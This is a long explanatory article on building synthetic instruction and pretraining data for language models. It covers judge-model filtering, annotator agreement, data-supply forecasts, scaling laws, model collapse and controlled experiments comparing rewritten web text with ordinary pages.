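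Llama-3.3 70B also wrote a full response to every question. For a science subset, a model compared each response with the reference answer, and Yuan and colleagues kept the pair only if the two agreed. Of 12,349 pairs, 7,646 (62 percent) passed. A disagreement can mean that the response is wrong, the reference answer is wrong, or the question is ambiguous. The filter removes the pair in all three cases, so it probably discards some good questions that were too hard for Llama.

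Llama-3.3 70B also rated the questions for quality. It gave at least 7 out of 10 to 98 percent of the NaturalReasoning questions, which it had written itself, and to 87 percent of the questions in the best of the other datasets.

### Rubrics and reasoning traces

A rubric can help where there is no single short answer to match. One for the potato question might give a point for saying that it is too early to dig, another for advising the gardener to cut the stems, and a third for advising a two-week wait. A judge model checks each point separately, so a partly correct answer gets partial credit, and the wording doesn't matter. However, each prompt needs its own rubric of this kind, even in a dataset with a million prompts.

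A general rubric takes less work because one text serves the whole dataset. Idahl and colleagues spent about two weeks on theirs, which is about 8,000 words long and defines every permitted label with examples and borderline cases. Such careful drafting may not always be necessary. In *MetaCurate* (2026), a search program repeatedly revised the criteria of a filter for coding-agent data. It reached 0.916 on the agreement measure that guided the search when it started from six handwritten criteria, and 0.912 when it started from a single generic one.

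Web pages often leave out the steps of a solution, so a strong model usually writes the reasoning traces. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions in OpenR1-Math, a set of 220,000 problems, and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote those in OpenThoughts3, which has 1.2 million. Cen and colleagues point out that this method, called distillation, ties the quality of the dataset to the ability of the teacher model.

Checking a reasoning trace against a reference answer can catch a wrong final answer, but not faulty steps that lead to a correct one. The pipeline in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) therefore adds other checks, such as running code, using judge models and testing whether several attempts at the same problem agree. The developers accept, repair or drop each candidate and limit the number of retries.

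### Small annotators that copy large ones

Large models are too expensive to run on every document in a web corpus, so Patel and colleagues had Llama-3.3 70B prepare training examples from only about 50,000 queries and a few hundred thousand documents. Models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters did most of the remaining work.

Idahl and colleagues used their 4-billion-parameter model to annotate about 500 million documents, which took about three and a half hours on 3,936 A100 GPUs. A 70-billion-parameter model would need about 17 times as much computation, or roughly two and a half days on the same GPUs.

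To train their small annotator models, Idahl and colleagues had several large models label a varied sample of documents according to the full rubric. The prompt for this was about 14,000 tokens, far longer than most web pages. The small models learned to produce the same kind of labels from an 800-token prompt. When the researchers gave the short prompt to some of the general-purpose models, the results got worse, so training had evidently taught the small models much of what the long prompt explains. The researchers had to label a few documents by hand because the content filters of commercial models blocked them.

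Idahl and colleagues then compared the annotators' labels for 3,000 documents with those of Google's Gemini-3-Pro. For labels on an ordered scale, they used quadratic weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − Σ (i − j)² Oᵢⱼ / Σ (i − j)² Eᵢⱼ

Here Oᵢⱼ is the share of documents that got label i from one annotator and j from the other. Eᵢⱼ is the share expected if each annotator had assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A difference of two steps counts four times as much as a difference of one. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance agreement gives 0.

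The overall score, which combines the measures for all the labels, was 0.779 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.729 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. The larger model also scored higher than Gemini-3-Flash, a general-purpose model. But the reference labels came from Gemini-3-Pro, so the score measures only how closely an annotator's labels match Gemini-3-Pro's.

### Generative Curation and the limits of agreement

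The newest system, described in *Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, 2026), uses much smaller annotators. It replaces the usual rules and classifiers with a language model and a plain-language description of useful training data. The model reads the raw code of a web page and either turns it into clean text or discards it. This yields 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM's method and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC's from the same pool of pages.

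To make the method practical for the whole web, Liang trained a cascade of three small models to copy the large one. In a typical cascade, a model that needs very little compute handles the easy cases, so the models that need more have fewer documents to process. This one combines fastText, a transformer with 26 million parameters, and a BERT model (a type often used to classify text) with 68 million. Even the BERT model is less than a fiftieth of the size of Flow Judge.

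The cascade agrees with the large model on 94.6 percent of filtering decisions, so the two disagree on 54 million of every billion documents.

The effect on the finished corpus depends on how many documents the large model keeps. If it keeps 100 million out of a billion and the disagreements are split evenly, the cascade also keeps 100 million, but 27 percent of them are documents that the large model would have discarded. If the large model keeps 500 million, the same 27 million documents make up only about 5 percent of the corpus. Kappa reflects this difference, since it would be 0.70 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. Percent agreement can be high even for a filter that discards everything, which would reach 90 percent agreement with a model that keeps a tenth of the documents.

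Agreement with the large model also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because the large model can be wrong. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no decision, exactly one of them is right, so the cascade's accuracy can differ from the large model's by at most 5.4 percentage points in either direction. If the large model is right for only 70 percent of documents, the cascade is right for between 64.6 and 75.4 percent.

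A filter's decision is right if it produces a better student model, which no annotator can judge from the page alone. Models trained on the cascade's selection predicted text better than those trained on the large model's selection, perhaps because a filter that needs less compute can search more of the crawl.

Agreement among large judges has the same limitation, since they may share a bias. *MetaCurate* had four models compare 100 pairs of recorded coding sessions, showing each pair in both orders. Any two judges agreed on 90 to 96 percent of the pairs, excluding pairs where either judge changed its choice when the order changed. Based on this result, it chose a judge that costs $0.004 per call over one that costs $0.14.

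### What filtering adds

Patel and colleagues tested their judging step by training 1.8-billion-parameter models on filtered and unfiltered pairs made from two web corpora, with the same number of tokens. MixEval consists of questions with reference answers, and on MT-Bench-101 a judge model scores open-ended answers out of 10. The last column gives AlpacaEval results, where a judge model chooses between the answers of the model trained on filtered pairs and the one trained on unfiltered pairs.

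| Source of the pairs | Pairs | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | MT-Bench-101 | Wins for the filtered version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues' corpus, 23 billion tokens | Unfiltered | 30.1 | 20.2 | 2.6 | |
| | Filtered | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | 46.5% |
| Nemotron-CC, 300 billion tokens | Unfiltered | 33.3 | 21.8 | 3.6 | |
| | Filtered | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | 61.4% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that judging improves performance overall, especially on AlpacaEval. The filtered version clearly won the direct comparison on the larger corpus but narrowly lost on the smaller one, although there it still beat models trained by older methods more often than the unfiltered version did. The MixEval results are mixed, so there is little sign that filtering helped the student learn more facts. The clearest gains are in tests where a model judges the answers, and Patel and colleagues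 also used a model's judgments to select the training pairs.

The consistency check in NaturalReasoning made even less difference. Yuan and colleagues tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on either the 12,349 unfiltered science pairs or the 7,646 that passed the check. Filtering raised the score on GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, from 31.82 to 32.15 percent. The test has 198 questions, so the gain is less than one question. On the broader MMLU-Pro, the score rose from 49.92 to 50.06 percent. The model did as well with 38 percent less data. But it had scored 31.82 and 49.79 percent on the two tests before any training on these pairs, so neither version of the data improved its scores much.

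*Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (2026) compares filtering with using a larger generator. The filters removed pairs with unsupported claims, pairs with low scores from a reward model, or both. For any given generator size, the choice of filter changed the overlap with reference texts by at most 0.010 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving from a generator with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 8 billion added 0.036. The researchers suggest that the Qwen3 models they used may have learned much of the material in pretraining, which would make them less sensitive to the quality of the new data.

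## What theory says about supply and about degradation

If a writer needed ten minutes for each prompt-response pair, the 1.08 billion pairs in FineInstructions would take about 90,000 years of full-time work. The argument for having models write the pairs instead has four premises:

1. Human-written pairs are scarce.
2. Web text is plentiful by comparison, but finite.
3. Each web page can yield several pairs.
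4. Models can produce the pairs cheaply.

FineInstructions already shows that developers can make far more instruction data than people could write. Supporters also conclude that models will keep improving on this data after ordinary text runs short. That doesn't follow from the premises, because a student model may learn little from a billion pairs that it couldn't have learned from the pages themselves.

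The first premise is the least controversial. Patel and colleagues note that many human-written instruction sets have only a few thousand examples. Others are larger but consist of academic language tasks that researchers converted with a few templates.

### How much public text there is

Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* (2024), still the standard estimate, puts the effective stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor for training and counts the rest more than once, since a model can learn from the same text several times. Counting repeats raised the figure by a factor of two to five, so the usable text without repeats probably amounts to between 60 and 150 trillion tokens.

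Epoch AI estimates with 80 percent confidence that developers will use up the stock of text between 2026 and 2032. The date depends on how they train. A model needs about 20 training tokens per parameter to get the best result from a fixed amount of computation. Developers often train a smaller model on more text, because smaller models take less computation to run. If they overtrain in this way by a factor of five, the stock lasts until 2027, and at a factor of 100 it would have run out in 2025.

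These forecasts can change a lot. In 2022 the same group expected developers to run out of high-quality text by 2024, based on a stock of about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers then found that carefully filtered web pages could work better than books and scientific papers, which made the usable supply about five times larger. The revised version of the full paper, *Will we run out of data?* (2022), still argues that human-written text can't sustain scaling beyond this decade.

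Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress at once. Developers could keep the dataset fixed and add parameters, which Epoch AI expects to be equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. But Dwarkesh's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* attributes most of the improvement in pretraining to data, although it did not investigate whether synthetic data can effectively expand a corpus.

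Repeating text helps for a while. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same 5 billion tokens of web text. After three passes, further training made its predictions worse. Three passes is near the low end of Epoch AI's range, perhaps because the model was large for so little text. At 20 tokens per parameter, it would have needed 60 billion tokens.

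### What more pages yield

The third premise is true of examples but not necessarily of tokens. Patel and colleagues generated six pairs per page but kept only about three, so that the pairs together were no longer than the page. This let every model in their comparison train on the same amount of text, but it also meant that about 300 billion tokens of web pages yielded only about as many tokens of pairs.

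A developer who wants more text could keep all six pairs, train on the pages as well, or convert each page again with other templates. All three are milder forms of repetition, because the facts stay the same and only the wording and the question change.

Adding new pages brings new facts but few new kinds of request. Patel and colleagues found that the number of distinct templates in use grows roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so doubling the documents multiplies the number of templates by about 1.18.

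| Increase in documents | Increase in pairs | Increase in distinct templates |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 1.18 times |
| 10 times | 10 times | 1.74 times |
| 18 times | 18 times | 2 times |
| 100 times | 100 times | 3.02 times |

FineInstructions has an average of about 250 pairs for each of the 4.3 million templates it uses. Doubling the number of documents would raise that average to about 425. If the same exponent holds, using all 18 million templates in the bank would take roughly 400 times as many documents. That is about 120 trillion tokens, or 40 percent of Epoch AI's estimate of the whole stock. The trend would probably break down before then, because hardly any pages are likely to contain answers to the last unused templates.

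Additional pairs can still be useful when the number of templates grows slowly. "What effects does diabetes have?" and "What effects does drought have?" share a template, but their answers teach different facts. The exponent measures the variety of requests, so a student model that lacks facts can still benefit from the hundredth use of a template, though one that lacks practice with unusual requests will gain much less.

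Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) get past the limit of a few questions per page by combining pages, in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*. Their system, SynthLLM, extracts concepts from several documents, links them in a graph, and has a model write questions about randomly chosen combinations. A thousand concepts make 499,500 possible pairs, so combinations are unlikely to run short. But often no page contains the answer, so a model has to work it out.

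### What the pairs cost

Roberts and colleagues give a formula for the cost of training on rewritten text, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps of a computer:

C = 6ND + 4N_r RD

The student model has N parameters and trains on D tokens, a fraction R of which are rewrites. The generator has N_r parameters. Training the student takes about six operations per parameter per token. Rewriting takes about two operations per generator parameter to read each source token and two to write each output token, or about four per rewritten token if both texts are the same length.

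A generator with 1.7 billion parameters uses 6.8 billion operations to produce each rewritten token. Training a student with 100 million parameters on that token takes only 0.6 billion, so rewriting takes 11 times as much computation as training. For a student with 22 billion parameters, training takes 132 billion operations per token, and rewriting adds about 5 percent. The fourth premise is therefore true when the generator is much smaller than the student. If the two are the same size, rewriting all of the text adds two thirds to the computation used for training.

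The formula leaves out rejected pairs and the judge models that reject them. It also assumes that developers use the rewrites for only one training run, although they can spread the cost over many. In *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the whole pipeline, including training the generator, accounted for 26.7 percent of the total cost for a 400-million-parameter student and 19.2 percent for a 1.1-billion-parameter student. *BeyondWeb* warns that naive methods can yield modest improvements at great cost.

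### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to small training runs and use to predict larger ones. For ordinary text, the usual form is

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts unseen text. Larger models and more data shrink the first two terms. E is the part that no amount of either can remove.

Qin and colleagues fitted a version for models that have already had pretraining. Model size is fixed during such training, so they dropped the first term and added a constant D_l for what the model already knew:

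L(D) = B/(D_l + D^β) + E

They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on up to 7.4 million synthetic mathematics problems and used the error rate on MATH, a set of competition problems, as L. Curves fitted to the smaller training sets correctly predicted the results for the largest. After training on that set, the 3-billion-parameter model solved 60.0 percent of the MATH problems and the 8-billion-parameter model solved 71.3 percent.

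The paper's more striking numbers are extrapolations. Its largest training set had 4.5 billion tokens, but its predictions go up to 4 trillion, nearly 900 times as many.

| Synthetic tokens | 3-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 billion (measured) | 60.0% | 71.3% |
| 10 billion (predicted) | 64.6% | 73.2% |
| 300 billion (predicted) | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| 1 trillion (predicted) | 83.1% | 82.6% |
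| 4 trillion (predicted) | 84.4% | 83.2% |

Qin and colleagues conclude that gains diminish after about 300 billion tokens. But their fitted curves also cross, predicting that the smaller model will be better at a trillion tokens. There is no obvious reason for this, which suggests that the fits are unreliable so far beyond the data. The paper supports the claim that synthetic mathematics problems remain useful up to a few billion tokens, but it can't establish where the gains end.

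*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* covers a longer range, with 1-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on up to 200 billion tokens. Formulas fitted to runs of up to 100 billion tokens predicted the 200-billion-token results with an error of 0.41 percent. Models trained only on question-and-answer rewrites did not do significantly better than models trained only on Common Crawl, while mixtures of the two did better than the rewrites alone. The study's forecasts extend to 8 trillion tokens, which is 40 times its longest run.

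Roberts and colleagues made the share of rewrites part of the law itself:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

E now depends on R, the rewrite fraction. As R increases, one part of E rises because rewrites replace natural text, and another falls because the student trains on more rewrites, so the best fraction depends on what the test contains. F is a penalty for repetition that grows with the number of extra passes over the natural text, (1−R)D/T − 1, where T is the number of natural tokens available and D is the number of training tokens. With 5 billion natural tokens and a 20-billion-token training run, the student makes three extra passes if there are no rewrites, but only one if half the training tokens are rewrites.

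When natural text was plentiful, the best fraction of synthetic text for predicting general web text was below 10 percent in the smallest runs, which used 3 × 10^18 operations. The law predicted that it would rise to 32 percent at 10^22 operations. Much of the rise occurs because running the same generator takes less compute relative to training a larger student. Roberts and colleagues then trained four models at the larger budget, with fractions of 0, 32, 50 and 100 percent. The 32 percent model predicted general web text best, and its loss was within 1.1 percent of the forecast. This is better evidence than a curve alone, because the researchers made the prediction before testing it at 33 times the largest budget used for the fit.

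For mathematics and code, the best fraction of synthetic text reached 100 percent. The generator, SmolLM2, had trained on specialized collections of both, while the natural text came from educational web pages with much less of either. SmolLM2's rewrites could therefore include some of what it had learned from those collections.

The law covers pages rewritten as tables, tutorials, mathematical explanations and FAQs. Only the FAQs resemble prompt-response pairs, so the percentages may not apply to instruction data.

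### What a rewrite can and cannot add

A generator has two sources of facts about the world, the document in front of it and what it learned in training. Information theory sets a limit on what it can get from them. Let F be some fact, X the document, G the generator's parameters and Y the pair it writes. Then

I(F; Y) ≤ I(F; X, G),

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. In words, the pair can't be more informative about the fact than the document and the generator are together. This is a case of the data-processing inequality, which applies to any procedure that has no other access to the world. Random sampling doesn't help, because the random numbers have nothing to do with the fact.

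The potato passage from the first section leaves out how deep to plant the tubers. If the generator didn't learn the depth in training either, any depth it adds will be a guess, even if it rewrites the passage a thousand times. Some of the guesses might be right, but the student model couldn't distinguish them from the wrong ones.

Rewriting can help a student model even when the generator knows no more than the student, because the inequality measures only the amount of information, not how hard it is to use. The number 8,633 already determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, so writing "8,633 = 89 × 97" adds no information in this sense, but it saves the reader the work of factoring. A reasoning trace does the same for a student model when it sets out steps that the page left implicit, and so does a question that requires facts from two different pages.

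Selection can help even if every selected word was already on the page. A student model trained on whole pages uses some of its training computation to learn to predict menus and footers. Patel and colleagues suggest that pairs make better use of this computation and give the student practice in the format its users will expect. A student trained on a page that says "cut the stems, then wait two weeks" may still not give that advice when someone asks about yellow leaves, and a pair that matches the question with the advice trains it to do so.

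Outside checking can go beyond the limit because it adds information from another source. If a generator gives 16 answers equal probability and running the code identifies the right one, the check adds log₂ 16, or 4 bits, that were in neither the page nor the generator. A judge model can also add information, but only if it has some that the generator lacks.

Roberts and colleagues tested rewriting with most of the generator's outside knowledge removed. They pretrained a generator on only 5 billion tokens of web text, had it rewrite that text, and then trained a student of the same size on the originals and the rewrites. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the student beat the best model trained only on the originals, however many times that model repeated them. The gain must have come mainly from presenting the same information in a more useful way.

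The generator's ability doesn't limit the student's either. In the experiment with plentiful text, the 22-billion-parameter student predicted 10 of 16 types of text better than its generator, SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, after about a tenth of the training computation. SmolLM2 was still slightly better on average across all 16, mainly because of code and social media. The student could overtake its generator because 68 percent of its training text was natural and it had 13 times as many parameters to learn from that text.

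### Model collapse

In the methods described so far, the generator rewrites human text once. The risks are different if each generation of models learns from the output of the last. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) describes model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollutes the next generation's training set. Models first lose rare content. Later, their output loses most of its variety and no longer resembles the original data.

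The main cause of degradation is sampling error, because a finite sample never represents its source perfectly. A model may also be unable to represent the true distribution, or the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. These errors can add up from one generation to the next.

A small example shows how sampling error alone removes variety. Suppose adult heights follow a normal distribution with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The first "model" is the mean and variance (the square of the standard deviation) estimated from the heights of M people. It generates M new heights, the next model is estimated from those, and so on.

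The variance estimate is unbiased, so on average it stays the same from round to round. But the changes multiply. If the variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, the average change is zero, yet the result is 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the original. After n rounds, the typical variance is roughly the original times e^(−n/(M−1)). Taking the square root gives these typical standard deviations:

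| People in each sample | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | After 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 6.1 cm | 0.8 cm | 0.0 cm |
| 101 | 9.5 cm | 7.8 cm | 0.8 cm |
| 1,001 | 10.0 cm | 9.8 cm | 7.8 cm |

With 11 people per sample, a model after 50 rounds produces almost nobody noticeably tall or short. The mean also drifts, and nothing pulls it back toward 170 cm. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, with a fixed sample size, the variance goes to zero with probability 1, while the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

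The table also shows that someone who plans a single round with a billion examples needn't worry about the theorem, because overall variety depends on the number of rounds relative to the sample size. Rare content is much easier to lose. If a fact appears on one page in a million, the probability that a random sample of a million pages misses it is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. Once a generation has lost the fact, later generations can't recover it from that generation's output.

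Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a small language model with 125 million parameters. They tuned it on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue every 64-token passage with another 64 tokens, and used the continuations to train the next generation. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token, so lower is better. When they used no original text after the first round, perplexity rose from about 20 to 28 over the generations. When they kept a random 10 percent of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

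The experiment made narrowing likely, because the model generated text with beam search, which looks for high-probability continuations. Even so, the later models could do part of the original task. The severe outcome in the theorem depends on replacing all the data in every round for an unlimited number of rounds.

### How much of the web models have written

Model-written pages are now mixed in with the rest of the web rather than replacing it in this way. For the Pew Research Center study *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran an AI-writing detector on 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, from January 2021 to July 2026. In the latest snapshot, 10 percent of the pages showed significant signs that AI had written or substantially edited them.

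That average includes many pages older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release in November 2022, the share was 35 percent. But only 10 to 15 percent of pages carry a machine-readable date, and those pages aren't a random sample of the web. According to the methodology Pew Research Center published with the study, researchers using a different archive also found a share of 35 percent for newly published websites.

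The detector flagged about 1 percent of pages from before ChatGPT, nearly all of them presumably by mistake. The same company's commercial version agreed with it on 96 percent of pages, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.61, so the overall trend is more reliable than the classification of any single page.

The share also varied by type of site in the first half of 2026, from 9.4 percent for .com addresses to 4.6 percent for .org and about 1 percent for .edu and .gov. A corpus that favors university and government pages would probably contain less model-written text than the crawl as a whole.

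If a model wrote the source page, a grounded pair that copies 80 percent of its answer from that page isn't 80 percent human-written, and it may repeat something the model invented. Roberts and colleagues reduced the problem by using only pages that Common Crawl had archived before 2023, but this excludes everything people have written since.

### Learning from contaminated data

The collapse result assumes that new data replaces old, but in practice developers can keep human text and add to it. According to *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026), Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 that the error can stay bounded when synthetic data accumulates alongside the original data. Dohmatob and colleagues replied in 2025 that collapse can persist as long as the synthetic fraction doesn't shrink toward zero. The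 two results are compatible because an error can stay bounded without disappearing.

Amin, Bie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Synthetic Data*, worked out how the outcome depends on the share of synthetic data. In their simplest problem, a learner estimates an average. Each round brings a new batch, in which a fraction α of the examples imitates the learner's previous estimate and the rest come from the real world. The learner can't tell them apart, so it averages everything it has ever received. If V_t is the variance of the estimate after round t, and the first round has a variance of 1, then

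V_t = ((t − 1 + α)/t)² V_{t−1} + 1/t².

Ten rounds of this formula give the following results. The last row is for a learner that keeps only the newest batch.

| Data after the first round | Variance after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| All real | 0.10 |
| 35% synthetic | 0.22 |
| 90% synthetic | 1.12 |
| All synthetic, added to the old data | 1.55 |
| All synthetic, replacing the old data | 10 |

Accumulating data therefore keeps the error bounded. With purely synthetic batches, the variance is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which approaches π²/6, or about 1.64. But a learner that stopped after the first round would have a variance of 1, so the synthetic data still does harm.

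If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the variance after t rounds falls in proportion to 1/t, as it does with clean data, although from a higher level. If more than half is synthetic, the variance falls more slowly. When 90 percent is synthetic, the number of rounds must eventually grow about 32-fold to halve the variance.

Errors can be more persistent in classification. Suppose the first training set contains no example of a rare question, and the model guesses the answer incorrectly. Its wrong answer then appears in later training data, along with correct answers from people. Ordinary training picks the answer that fits the most examples, so the model recovers only if the correct answers catch up. If the model supplies a fraction α of the new answers and α is above one half, the probability that the correct answers never catch up is 2α − 1. This is 20 percent if the model supplies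 60 percent of the new answers, and 80 percent if it supplies 90 percent.

Pew's 35 percent is below the threshold, but it is an average over all subjects. For a rare question, only the share among answers to that question matters, and a few automated sites could easily supply most of those answers.

Amin and colleagues also proved that other learning methods can reach the right answer at any level of contamination below 100 percent. One of them compares labels with the learner's previous model. Any label that disagrees with that model must have come from the real world, so it shows where the model is wrong. The proof assumes that real labels are always correct and that synthetic labels come only from that previous model. The web contains human mistakes and text from many companies' models, so a disagreement there is much weaker evidence that the learner's model is wrong.

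A larger difference is that synthetic examples in the theory only reproduce what the model has already learned, so they can't improve it, while an instruction pair made from a human-written web page has a source outside the model. The theory therefore describes the danger of accidental contamination, and of data that a model generates from memory to train its successors, much better than it describes careful conversion of human text.

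### Checking outputs and improving over generations

Another reply is to check synthetic data before training on it. Suppose a generator is right 70 percent of the time, and a checker accepts 90 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones. About 91 percent of the accepted answers are then correct. If the checker makes the same errors as the generator and accepts 80 percent of the wrong answers, only about 72 percent of the accepted answers are correct. Luo and colleagues cite work by Feng and colleagues in which selecting data with a verifier prevented collapse, and work by Drayson and colleagues that used detectors of machine-written text to reduce it.

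Developers want each model to be better than the last, which is a more ambitious goal than preventing collapse. Luo and colleagues studied this kind of improvement for instruction tuning. They started with human data. In each round, they had the current model write new instructions, added these to the data, and tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the whole set. Every method they compared used GPT-5-mini, a stronger outside model, to check the answers.

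Simple self-generation hadn't caused collapse after five rounds, but it hadn't helped either. All five models in the study averaged higher on four reasoning tests when tuned on the human data alone than when pairs made by Self-Instruct were added. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 46.3 percent before any tuning, 47.5 percent after tuning on the human data alone, and 46.7 percent with the Self-Instruct pairs added.

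The average did not show that some skills had improved while others had got worse. Luo and colleagues estimated the skills of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from its answers to school arithmetic problems. Synthetic data had made the model better at handling money and data, where it was already strong, but worse at algebra and scheduling, where it was weak. A model that generates its own exercises without guidance tends to produce more of what it already does well.

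Their method, KITE, counteracts this by asking for questions about the weak skills. It also makes unlikely wording more common in these questions by multiplying the probability of each possible next token by a power of its rank. With a power of 1, probabilities of 80, 15 and 5 percent become 64, 24 and 12 percent after rescaling. The model then answers each new question several times. KITE keeps questions whose plausible answers differ moderately, because complete agreement suggests there is little to learn and wild disagreement suggests the question is too hard.

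KITE's average scores were 0.7 to 1.0 percentage points higher than those for human data alone. In a longer run with the 3-billion-parameter model, scores on all four tests rose in each of nine generations, by smaller and smaller amounts. Targeting the weak skills was essential, because without that step the 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 43.2 percent, slightly below its score before any tuning.

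The models wrote their own questions, but GPT-5-mini checked and corrected the form of their answers. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that this involves some distillation. Nine generations of steady gains are therefore compatible with the information limit, since each round brought in some knowledge from a stronger model.

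## Controlled pretraining experiments

Researchers can't work out from theory how much a student model learns from rewritten pages, so they train matched models from scratch on different text and compare their test scores. One of the most detailed comparisons is by Niklaus and colleagues, most of whom work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets. They used the results to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of rewritten web pages.

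### How the FinePhrase experiments worked

Each 1.2-billion-parameter student normally trained on about 21 billion tokens, half ordinary web text and half rewritten pages. Both halves came from FineWeb-HQ, the pages that FineWeb's classifier had scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for educational value. Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, usually did the rewriting.

The evaluation of the student models covered 12 tests in six categories: general knowledge, reading comprehension, reasoning, language understanding, mathematics and tables. Each question came after three worked examples. The published average gives every category the same weight. The scores probably measure how far a model is above chance, because the student trained on DCLM scored 9.25 on HellaSwag, where random guessing among the four options would be right 25 percent of the time.

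| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| DCLM web pages | 13.77 |
| FineWeb-HQ web pages | 11.82 |
| **FineWeb-HQ pages, half of them rewritten as:** | |
| Mathematical word problems | 15.31 |
| Tables, each with a question and answer | 14.83 |
| Varied question-answer pairs | 14.58 |
| FAQs | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 14.30 |
| Continuations of the page | 13.73 |
| Guided rewrites, with planning first | 13.72 |
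| Condensed versions | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style paraphrases | 13.14 |
| Lists of facts | 13.11 |
| Summaries | 13.01 |
| Textbook-style passages | 11.81 |

Niklaus and colleagues use DCLM as their main baseline because it was the best existing dataset they tried. But DCLM consists of different pages, so that comparison changes both the source pages and whether they were rewritten. Compared with FineWeb-HQ, the text that the generator rewrote, 11 of the 12 formats improved the student, and word problems added 3.49 points.

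### Seed noise and the reading test

Two students trained on the same text get slightly different scores because some choices, such as their starting parameters and the order of the documents, are random. A number called a seed fixes these choices. To measure the effect of both, Niklaus and colleagues trained 72 models, using nine combinations of seeds, four student sizes, and either FineWeb-HQ alone or a half-and-half mixture of FineWeb-HQ and tables. The standard deviation across seeds ranged from 0.16 to 0.49 points, while the tables added between 4.71 and 5.23 points, which is far too much to be due to chance.

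Most of the other comparisons rest on single runs and much smaller gaps. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.2, the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of about 0.28, so a gap of less than roughly 0.6 points could easily be noise. Word problems and tables clearly beat DCLM by this measure. The FAQs' lead of 0.68 is only just above the threshold, and the tutorials' lead of 0.53 could be noise. The order of tables, question-answer pairs, FAQs and tutorials is also uncertain, because each is within 0.6 points of the next.

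Even this threshold may be too low. The repeated runs covered only FineWeb-HQ and one table mixture, and they varied the student's training but reused the same generated tables.

Much of the lead over DCLM comes from a single test, SQuAD v2, which consists of questions about a passage, including some that can't be answered from it. The student trained with word problems scored 53.81 and the DCLM student scored 42.56. SQuAD v2 is one of two tests in its category, so it counts for a twelfth of the average. The 11.25-point gain therefore contributes 0.94 of the word problems' 1.54-point lead. For FAQs, SQuAD v2 contributes 0.64 of the 0.68-point lead.

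A model trained on millions of questions with answers has seen text similar to this test, while one trained only on web pages mostly hasn't. Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that matching a test's format more closely is not the same as improving the pretraining data. But familiarity with the format can't be the whole explanation, because scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 17.31 with FineWeb-HQ alone to between 20.73 and 22.76 with the four formats the researchers designed themselves.

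### FineInstructions against ordinary pretraining

Patel and colleagues trained students on prompt-response pairs with no ordinary web text. They compared their pairs with the original pages and with earlier synthetic datasets made from the same collections. The students had 1.8 billion parameters and were trained for one pass over each dataset from Nemotron-CC, or four passes over each dataset from the smaller corpus that Cheng and colleagues released with Instruction Pre-Training in 2024.

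The table's last column shows how often a judge model preferred the FineInstructions student's answers on AlpacaEval to those of the student in that row.

| Training data | MixEval | MixEval, hard questions | MT-Bench-101 | Wins for FineInstructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheng and colleagues' corpus, 23 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Web pages | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
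| FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | |
| **Nemotron-CC, 300 billion tokens** | | | | |
| Web pages | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| Rephrased pages | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
| Question-answer pairs | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| Nemotron-CC's full synthetic mixture | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | |

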